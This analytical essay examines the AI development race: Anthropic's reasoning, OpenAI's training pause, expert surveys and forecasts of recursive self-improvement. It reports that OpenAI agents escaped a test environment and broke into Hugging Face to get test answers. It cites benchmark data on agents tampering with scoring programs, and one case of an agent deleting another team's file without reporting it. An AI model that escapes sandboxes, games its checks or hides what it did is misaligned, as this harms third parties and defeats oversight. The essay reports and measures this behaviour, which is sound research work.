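Anthropic's reasoning depends on a broader argument for joining a race that one considers dangerous. The argument is that somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not a careful company does, and that it is better for a careful developer to get there first because it is more likely to test its models properly and to stop if they prove dangerous. A developer at the frontier can also study the strongest models, show that safeguards are affordable and advise governments with some authority. If it drops out, it loses these opportunities and the other developers continue.

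Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, rejected the reasoning of people at the company who, he said, "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves" (City AM, *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*). Fortune (2026) reported his view that they understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first".

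Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of disaster is 20% if a careful company wins the race and 50% if either of two careless rivals does. If the careful company drops out, the chance is 50%. If it stays and all three are equally likely to win, the chance is 40%. Staying is therefore better, unless the extra competition makes everybody hurry and adds more than 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster whoever wins.

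Gan's model suggests that the added haste could be larger than that. In the model, adding a third developer raised the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. However, all the developers in it are equally careful, so the third adds haste and no benefit. The argument depends on how much more careful Anthropic is than its rivals and how much its entry sped them up, and nobody knows either.

Every competitor can make the same argument. If three companies each believe they are the most careful, all three stay in the race, and at least two of them are wrong. Treasury Secretary Bessent's reason for not pausing applies the same reasoning to countries.

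### Anthropic's "race to the top"

One part of the case for staying in the competition can be checked against how companies have behaved. Anthropic hoped its safety policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies have reason to strengthen their safeguards instead of weakening them. Employees, customers and legislators might ask why other developers lacked a similar policy, and a voluntary practice might eventually become law.

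Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The timing alone doesn't prove that Anthropic caused any of this, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* provides direct evidence of copying. It states that OpenAI's reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework informed OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track.

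Companies have copied one another's documents and procedures, which burden them much less than a delay would. Pausing would have been a large sacrifice, and Anthropic gave up on keeping its promise to do so unilaterally. A race to the top seems to work best for safeguards that a company can add without falling behind competitors. Companies could also copy one another's weaker commitments, as GovAI fears.

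### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

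The signatories have little else in common. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart among them. It also lists Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who wants AI development to be much more cautious, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that despite their disagreements, they all feared any company that convinces itself that its own power is the same as "the greater good".

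Constantin also lists CAIS's charges that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The two versions of the policy show that the charge about pausing is accurate. The statement goes too far in saying that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly", since the company published the new policy with a long explanation. In that explanation, Anthropic answers the charge by arguing that a pause by one company would let less careful developers set the pace. Anthropic says it has become more open in return, with risk reports every three to six months and outside reviews of some of them.

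Under the argument for having a careful developer, a company should build the technology and also warn about it, so doing both is not necessarily hypocritical. Hendrycks's objection goes deeper, because the argument requires somebody to judge that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and that its presence does more good than harm. Anthropic currently makes that judgement itself, and it has a strong financial incentive to decide in its own favour.

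Karpf makes a related objection, though he accepts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is sincere. He thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also thinks the regulation Amodei proposes would benefit Anthropic because the company already does much of what the rules would require. A rule can be good for both the public and the company that suggests it, but a company that supports only rules it already follows has not shown that it would give up much for safety.

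### A delay at OpenAI

OpenAI interrupted its training in the summer of 2026, which suggests that competition does not simply force every developer to cut safety as far as possible. In July, a group of its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI also concluded that Astra, which it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

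According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement-learning training meant to prepare models for release. In mid-August it was also holding off on its largest planned run of that kind, along with many Astra and cybersecurity projects that did not yet meet a stricter security standard. The company said it was adding monitoring and using more compute to understand how its models reason.

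These safety measures slowed OpenAI down for weeks while rivals were close behind, but they seem to fall short of what the *Preparedness Framework* calls for. Under its 2025 wording, OpenAI would halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August, and it released GPT-6 Astra 16 days after Axios reported the rewriting.

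Spending on safety is harder to judge from outside. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected its security standard to require about 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. That is a substantial share, but some of this work would be worth doing for commercial reasons alone, because it keeps rivals from stealing the company's models.

### Large differences in cheating

Gray Swan's results, published in December 2026, do not show the similarly low standards that a race to the bottom should also produce among competitors. Its test measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores its work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model is tested on 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up space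 in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). It also reports that the seven models that cheated least were all made by OpenAI or Anthropic. These two companies compete more closely than any others, so competition has not prevented them from training agents that follow the rules. Rivalry between companies also can't explain why one Google model cheats nearly eight times as often as another.

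The exact ranking depends on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its own capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). In its cybersecurity tasks, older OpenAI models tried to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and Anthropic's in 7.8% to 9.1%, according to 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026). Anthropic therefore ranks ahead of OpenAI on this test, the reverse of Gray Swan's order. AISI thinks that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains its models, including alignment training, and not just on how capable they are. If so, low rates are at least partly something a company chooses to work for.

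A customer who asks an agent to repair a program will soon notice if it has only fooled the tests, and may switch to a competitor. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to prevent this. Rivalry can improve safety in this case because the buyer suffers from the failure and can see it. Askell and colleagues found that both conditions are missing from much of AI safety.

Competition gives much less protection against failures that customers never see. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI, which also made the model with the lowest cheating rate. They ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, so customers could not have compared it with a rival's, and the people harmed by the attack had not bought it.

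## Whether a lead lasts: evidence from earlier races, copying and self-improvement

Hurrying to be first makes sense only if the winner gains something that outlasts its lead. In most industries, the advantage ends when rivals catch up. A company whose model is four months ahead may sell more for only those four months. People who want the United States to win the AI race believe that a short lead in AI could become permanent.

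### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers doing decades of military research in a few years. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, whose technology was some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost 3,000 or more. Aschenbrenner argues that if AI compresses decades of research into years, a lead of one to three years could be equally decisive. If AI also improves itself quickly, a few months might be enough.

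Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome those too. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

A country might also come to dominate without fighting. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers what happens if economic growth keeps speeding up after AGI. If one country is a year ahead of another on the same path, its economy is always larger by one year's growth. At 3% a year it is only 3% larger, but at 100% a year it is twice the size.

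Aschenbrenner also fears what a dictator would do with such power. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who could refuse an order. Robots that obeyed one leader perfectly would remove that check, and the dictatorship might never end.

His argument that a country must be winning to be careful about safety is the hardest to dismiss. A country with a two-year lead, he says, could stop for six months at a dangerous stage to study its models, while one with a two-month lead could not. He doubts that a treaty would hold, since either side could abandon it and reach superintelligence first. *Racing to the Precipice* supports him on the value of a lead, but in its model hostility between rivals does as much damage as a short lead.

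American officials have mostly added to the hostility. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President Vance's worry that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

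Delay would also leave people without treatments that could save them. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. About 60 million people die each year, so if the new medicine prevented even 5% of those deaths, a year's delay would mean three million more deaths. This is a reason to want the technology soon, whoever builds it, rather than a reason to be first. But a year's delay would also save about three million lives in expectation, counting only the eight billion people now alive, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about 0.04 percentage points.

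### The case that nobody can win

Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, think "race" is the wrong word. In their view, developers are accumulating capabilities with no finish line, and the leader's discoveries soon help everyone else. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built some of its models on Meta's Llama, and Meta reportedly then set up teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques.

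They also doubt that leading the race brings a lasting commercial advantage. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, which protects the leader, but this effect is weak for AI models. Customers can switch, and many care more about price, speed or reliability than about using the most capable model.

Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could keep a military lead for good only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research and watching it forever, or threatening it with annihilation. If officials mean this by winning, they should tell the public. Aschenbrenner doesn't call for conquest, but he wants democracies to use their lead to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". The two sides therefore disagree less about what a lasting victory involves than about whether a lead of a few months or years could achieve it, and whether anyone should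 try.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious obstacle to turning a lead in AI into military dominance. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not make a disarming first strike reliable, because nobody could test the attack in advance and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or keep them off computer networks. If a rival has 200 warheads and an attack destroys each one independently with a probability of 99%, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, and on average two survive. Superintelligence might do better than 99%, but a president who ordered the attack would still risk losing several cities. Fearon's argument seems strong when the lead is a matter of months, but it is weaker when the AI is so far beyond human ability that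 nobody can say what would be difficult for it.

### How quickly Chinese developers catch up

Epoch AI estimates that the gap between American and Chinese models averages seven months, which is closer to the two months Aschenbrenner feared than to the two years he wanted.

Some recent figures make the gap look smaller. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a 6% difference in performance in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October. However, percentages can mislead when models approach the top of a test. If the leader scores 60 and the follower 50, the gap is 17%. If they later score 96 and 93, the gap is 3%, but the follower may still need eight months to gain those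 three points.

Estimates in months vary too. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), from late November, described a gap of up to nine months. None of these figures is evidence that either country is gaining a permanent lead.

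The fastest well-known case of catching up involved reasoning models, which work through long chains of steps before answering. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it had trained it. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson think o1's existence was the most useful information, because competitors learned from it that the approach worked at scale. This makes it hard to keep a lead through secrecy. But the model DeepSeek matched was no longer OpenAI's best, since OpenAI had announced o1's successor, o3, in December.

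Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is a more direct way to copy. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic has said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Assuming 1,000 tokens per exchange, that would be about 16 billion tokens, or roughly 1% of what Chinchilla was trained on in 2022. Copying on that scale can't replace pre-training, though it may teach a model that already knows a great deal how to use that knowledge. The company doing the copying also still needs chips. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts interviewed for *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said this wasn't the only explanation for the companies' progress.

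Chips are harder to copy than methods. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades because they depend on factories, capital and skills that nobody has fully written down. A country with one-seventh of its rival's computing power, which is Wang's ratio, would be about 14 months behind if only compute mattered and frontier training compute grew fivefold a year. The measured gap is half that. The calculation is rough, since neither country puts all its chips into one training run, but it suggests that copying and more efficient methods make up for much of the missing hardware.

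Aschenbrenner trusted the chip advantage less. He pointed out that China could already make 7-nanometre chips, the generation of Nvidia's A100, and that Huawei's version was only two to three times worse in performance per dollar. He also thought electricity would become a tighter limit than chips, and said China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. Arbel and Tokson wrongly say China added that much in 2024 alone, when it added about a third of the American total.

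Ahmed names export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers. If the gap now widens, that will suggest that American policy can lengthen a lead, but it won't be clear which measure was responsible. A lead of nine months instead of seven would still be well short of two years.

### METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic

All of this evidence comes from a period when people did most AI research. If AI takes over the research, the leader's model helps build the next one, and a lead might grow by itself.

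METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 looking for signs that AI was speeding up AI development. It studied test results for released and unreleased models, figures on compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, and AI raises that to about twice as fast.

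The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which models learn most easily. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so outsiders can't check the main reasons for the conclusion. The redactions show that Anthropic expects its rivals to gain from what it knows, as Arbel and Tokson would predict.

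A doubling of the pace of AI progress implies a much larger increase in research productivity. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. For total progress to rise from 1 to 2, algorithms must supply 1.5 instead of 0.5, or three times as much. Cotra uses a range of two to three. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of research labour, so labour must be four to nine times as productive. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra's final, very uncertain estimate is about ten times. Anthropic's staff have informally reported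 a figure of about 12.

These figures depend heavily on the first estimate. With a speed-up of 1.4 instead of 2, algorithms would have to supply 0.9 instead of 0.5, or 1.8 times as much. Labour would then need to be only about three times as productive, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress, to roughly double the earlier pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but disagrees about how close those models had come to the policy's warning levels. METR considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based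 on what it expected from future models.

### What would make a lead permanent

Faster research at one company does not necessarily lengthen its lead in time. A follower that goes through the same acceleration seven months later stays seven months behind, but the gap in capability can grow. The length of task that the best models can complete was doubling every 3.6 months in November, so a developer seven months behind had a model that could handle tasks about a quarter as long. If the doubling time halved, a developer seven months behind would have a model that could handle tasks about one fifteenth as long.

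For this to lock in a lead, the acceleration would first have to continue. In July, METR (2026) published a note by two of its researchers on the economics of recursive self-improvement, which lists reasons the acceleration might not last. One is a shortage of data, or of compute for training and experiments. Another is that AI might become very good at research on algorithms without improving as much at anything else. The researchers do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* examines the fixed supply of chips and the months that each training run takes. Both would slow progress, but more efficient algorithms could also shorten experiments and training runs.

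Arbel and Tokson were more doubtful in May, because returns normally diminish and hardware and electricity set limits. METR's findings have weakened that objection. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes full recursive self-improvement more cautiously, as neither reached nor inevitable.

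Leaks would also have to be too slow to matter. A comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that spies, departing staff and published papers spread ideas at an ordinary human pace, so leaks would not become 100 times faster if the leader's research did. Distillation would not help rivals much either if the leader kept its best models for internal use, because rivals could not query them. Theft would still work. Aschenbrenner warned that a country that stole the weights of an automated researcher could start its own acceleration at once, and might overtake the leader by being less careful.

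Lastly, the leader would have to turn better models into something that followers could not later acquire. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the think tank RAND, Sytsma (2026) models this with two economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Wider use generates experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware, while imitation helps the follower. A much simpler version has only two numbers, the rate at which these feedbacks widen the gap and the rate at which imitation narrows it. If the feedbacks widen the gap by 30% a year and imitation narrows it by 50%, the gap halves about every three and a half years. If the feedbacks widen it by 70% instead, it doubles in the same time.

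Sytsma finds both outcomes across thousands of simulations, and a lead can become permanent even without recursive self-improvement. Sytsma's summary of the model adds that building equally good models, as DeepSeek did, does not by itself close a follower's gap in use or infrastructure. The model is the best answer to Arbel and Tokson because it allows for leaks of knowledge and still produces lasting leads. It also suggests that followers should act while the gap is small, so they have a reason to hurry too. But the model assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly and that nobody loses control of it.

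The gaps measured so far look more like Sytsma's converging case. Three American companies are within months of one another, and all of them use AI in their research. To gain a permanent lead, one of them would have to accelerate much sooner than the rest or keep its methods secret for longer than OpenAI kept o1's.

### The Moon, the missile gap and the atomic bomb

Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* compared AI with the races of the last century and noted that the earlier victories had not lasted long or meant much. The races to the bomb and the Moon, and the supposed missile race that came between them, ended in very different ways.

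The Moon race had a clear end. President Kennedy set the goal in 1961, and in July 1969 two Americans walked on the Moon while the world watched. Both countries then stopped hurrying. NASA cancelled its last three planned landings, and its share of federal spending fell from over 4% in 1966 to under 1% by 1975. The Soviet Union lost little besides prestige, and turned to space stations. Both programmes had hurried at the expense of safety. In 1967 three American astronauts died in a fire during a ground test, and a Soviet cosmonaut died in a new spacecraft whose uncrewed test flights had all gone wrong.

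The AI race has no single end point like the Moon landing, and AI companies have customers. Apollo earned no revenue, so Congress could save money by stopping once the United States had won. An AI company that stopped after reaching AGI would give up its income just when its product was most valuable.

The missile gap shows how a country can race against a rival that is barely competing. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence expected it to build long-range missiles quickly. Kennedy campaigned on the danger, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

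| | Soviet long-range missiles |
|---|---|
| US estimate of August 1958, for 1960 | 100 |
| Same estimate, for 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
| US estimate of September 1961, after satellite photographs | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actually operational in 1961 | about 4 |

The United States had several dozen of its own by then. It kept building after learning the truth, and by 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, which really was behind, then built hundreds more to catch up.

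Americans may be making a similar mistake about China. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and its published targets are mostly about putting AI to use. The comparison fails on capability, however, because anyone can download a leading Chinese model and test it, while nobody outside the Soviet Union could count its missiles before the satellites flew. Outsiders still can't see what China intends to build next or how good its unreleased models are.

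Scientists urged the American government to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. In late 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was far from building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but almost no one else did. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August. The project had lost its original rival, but it had money, momentum and a new use. An AI developer might likewise continue at full speed if China dropped out.

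The atomic bomb is also the best historical test of how long a decisive lead lasts. The Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. Spies had supplied the design, and Hiroshima had shown that a bomb would work, much as o1 later showed that reasoning models would. During those four years the United States did not disarm the Soviet Union, and its monopoly did not deter the Soviets from blockading Berlin.

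Aschenbrenner draws a more hopeful lesson from nuclear history. He argues that American leadership produced the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. But the main treaty dates from 1968, when five countries had the bomb, and the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated its central terms together. Fear shared by two equal powers contributed at least as much to the treaty as the earlier American lead did.

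AI may differ from atomic bombs in being able to improve itself. Atomic bombs could not design better bombs, so the American lead was not self-reinforcing. If AI does speed up its own development, four years could be far more time than a leader needs to secure its lead.

### When one country's defence looks like a threat

A race can begin even if neither country wants to dominate the other. Suppose the United States builds data centres because it fears falling behind. China can't tell whether they are meant to defend the United States or to disarm China, so it builds more of its own, and Americans see this as proof that they were right to worry. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. In terms of the stag hunt, each country's precautions lower the other's trust, until going fast is the better choice for both. Arbel and Tokson suspect that talk of a race helps create one in this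 way.

AI makes the dilemma worse than missiles did because there is little to count. Rendall and colleagues point out that measurements of AI capability are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead and both expect to win a war. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims.

Specialists disagree about whether a faster race is safer. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI, when states guess at each other's abilities, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. Kreps's argument works only if everybody can recognise when AGI has arrived, because without that end point a faster race would not end the uncertain period.

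### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. The rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then physically attack data centres if necessary. Each state knows this, so none would expect to gain from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities.

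The plan is attractive partly because it needs neither trust nor a treaty. It would also remove much of the reason to race, because a developer that expects to be sabotaged just before the finish gains little by being ahead.

The main objection is that nobody would know when to attack. In nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate for an act that everybody can recognise, the explosion of a bomb. A state sabotaging a rival's AI project would have to act before the project succeeds, in response to a training run that may look like any other, and governments have not agreed on which capability would bring dominance. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that cyberattacks would do enough damage, and find it hard to imagine a nuclear power bombing another's data centres over research that appears harmless. They think such an attack becomes more likely if the rival's AI is visibly improving itself.

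Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, adds that sabotage is difficult to deter by threatening punishment, because the victim may not know who carried out a covert attack. He also stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A government that mistakes an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance may start a needless war. But if a government waits for proof, its rival may already have copied the finished model to places the government cannot reach.

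## What experts, employees and the public believe about the race and its destination

Leaders get their beliefs about the race partly from experts and developers' staff, and in democracies they also answer to voters. Worry about AI is common in all three groups. Opinions about where the race leads are much harder to compare, partly because researchers have asked different questions.

### What 272 experts expect from competition

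*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 24 risks, conducted with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race to build and use AI, making them more likely to release unsafe systems.

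For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Assuming that companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave competitive dynamics an average score of 3.49. It tied for the highest score with two other risks, dangerous AI capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts gave competition a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe.

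The definition of catastrophe included any event causing more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion. One participant noted that a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year would lose $100 billion if they were unemployed for a year, even if society was otherwise flourishing. The 16.6% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of human extinction. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

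Individual experts were further apart than the 95% confidence interval of 12.0% to 21.6%, which describes the uncertainty in the average. Across the 24 risks, they disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. They also had different harms in mind when they commented on competition. One expected companies to release models they privately thought would do great harm, as car and chemical makers had done with their products. Another blamed competition for chatbots that tell users whatever keeps them talking, and cited a teenager's suicide. A third, who changed scores after reading the other comments, mentioned recursive self-improvement.

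A more hopeful participant thought there were "very easy things" developers could do to make the race less intense, such as jointly owning an insurance company and policing one another through it. This expert was less certain about rivalry between countries. The panel as a whole was also fairly hopeful, and its average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competition fell from 16.6% to 7% if companies and governments made "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce risks. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those efforts vague, so the lower figure does not show support for any particular remedy. One expert could have imagined companies sharing accident reports, and another a licensing law.

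Only 68 of the 272 experts rated competitive dynamics, because each expert rated just the risks they claimed to know about. Experts who study competition probably think it matters more than other experts do. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, competition did not make the top five, although it had tied for first on severity.

Only nine of the 227 panelists who named a type of employer worked at a frontier AI company, and only 17 of the 211 whose region is known were in Asia. Some panelists had nominated themselves, and only 20% of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track completed the survey. All the panelists answered before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and before METR reported faster progress there, so their views may have changed since.

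### Doubts in early 2025 that scaling would lead to AGI

Some months before the Delphi panel, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asked its community whether more compute would produce AGI, a question the panel did not consider. The survey had 475 respondents. *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute* (zohaibahd) reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

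News coverage made this result look more precise than it was. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the question as one about large language models, but it covered all current approaches to AI. Both articles also reported the 76% as a share of all 475 respondents, but respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Only about 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose AI with a physical body, so the 76% probably comes from a smaller group that was interested in AGI.

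About 67% of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. Academics don't profit when a company raises money for a bigger data centre, which is a reason to trust their doubts. But they had less experience of the largest models, and many had spent their careers on other methods. Among those who answered the question on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. That estimate now looks too high, because an Anthropic mathematician has since used an unreleased version of Claude, a language model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

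It is harder to say whether the 76% were wrong about AGI, because there is no agreed definition of it. Models have improved enormously since the survey, but developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, so today's models may not count as scaled-up versions of the approaches respondents had in mind. The survey is best read as a record of what one mostly academic community believed in early 2025.

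### Forecasts that date different milestones

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task would exist before 2028.

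The group has dated several milestones this year, and the dates are easy to confuse:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Automated coder: a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones | Mid-2028, the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance before 2029 |
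| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, according to all the forecasters |
| November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The April figure comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, from late 2029. The group shortened its timeline by more than the roughly one year that a comparison with the November forecast for AI researchers might suggest, because an automated researcher has to do more than write code.

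The same term can have different definitions. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defined a superhuman AI researcher as a system that can do the best human researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. Under the newer definition, a company might prefer a huge number of AI researchers even if none was quite as good as the best human.

These forecasts also conflict less with the AAAI survey than they seem to. The forecasters think AI will soon take over AI research, and automated researchers could discover new methods. A respondent who thought current approaches would never scale to AGI could therefore expect AGI in 2027 without contradiction. The two groups would still disagree about whether current approaches are good enough to automate the research.

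The forecasters changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. From that estimate, they calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that their forecasts had barely changed, and even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

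Lifland and colleagues checked the new forecast with several simple extrapolations, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Most of these methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures on how much AI helps its staff, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If those inputs are too high, several of the forecasts will be too early. Lifland and colleagues say that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that these would change the main conclusion. They could not firmly explain why their earlier model had been wrong.

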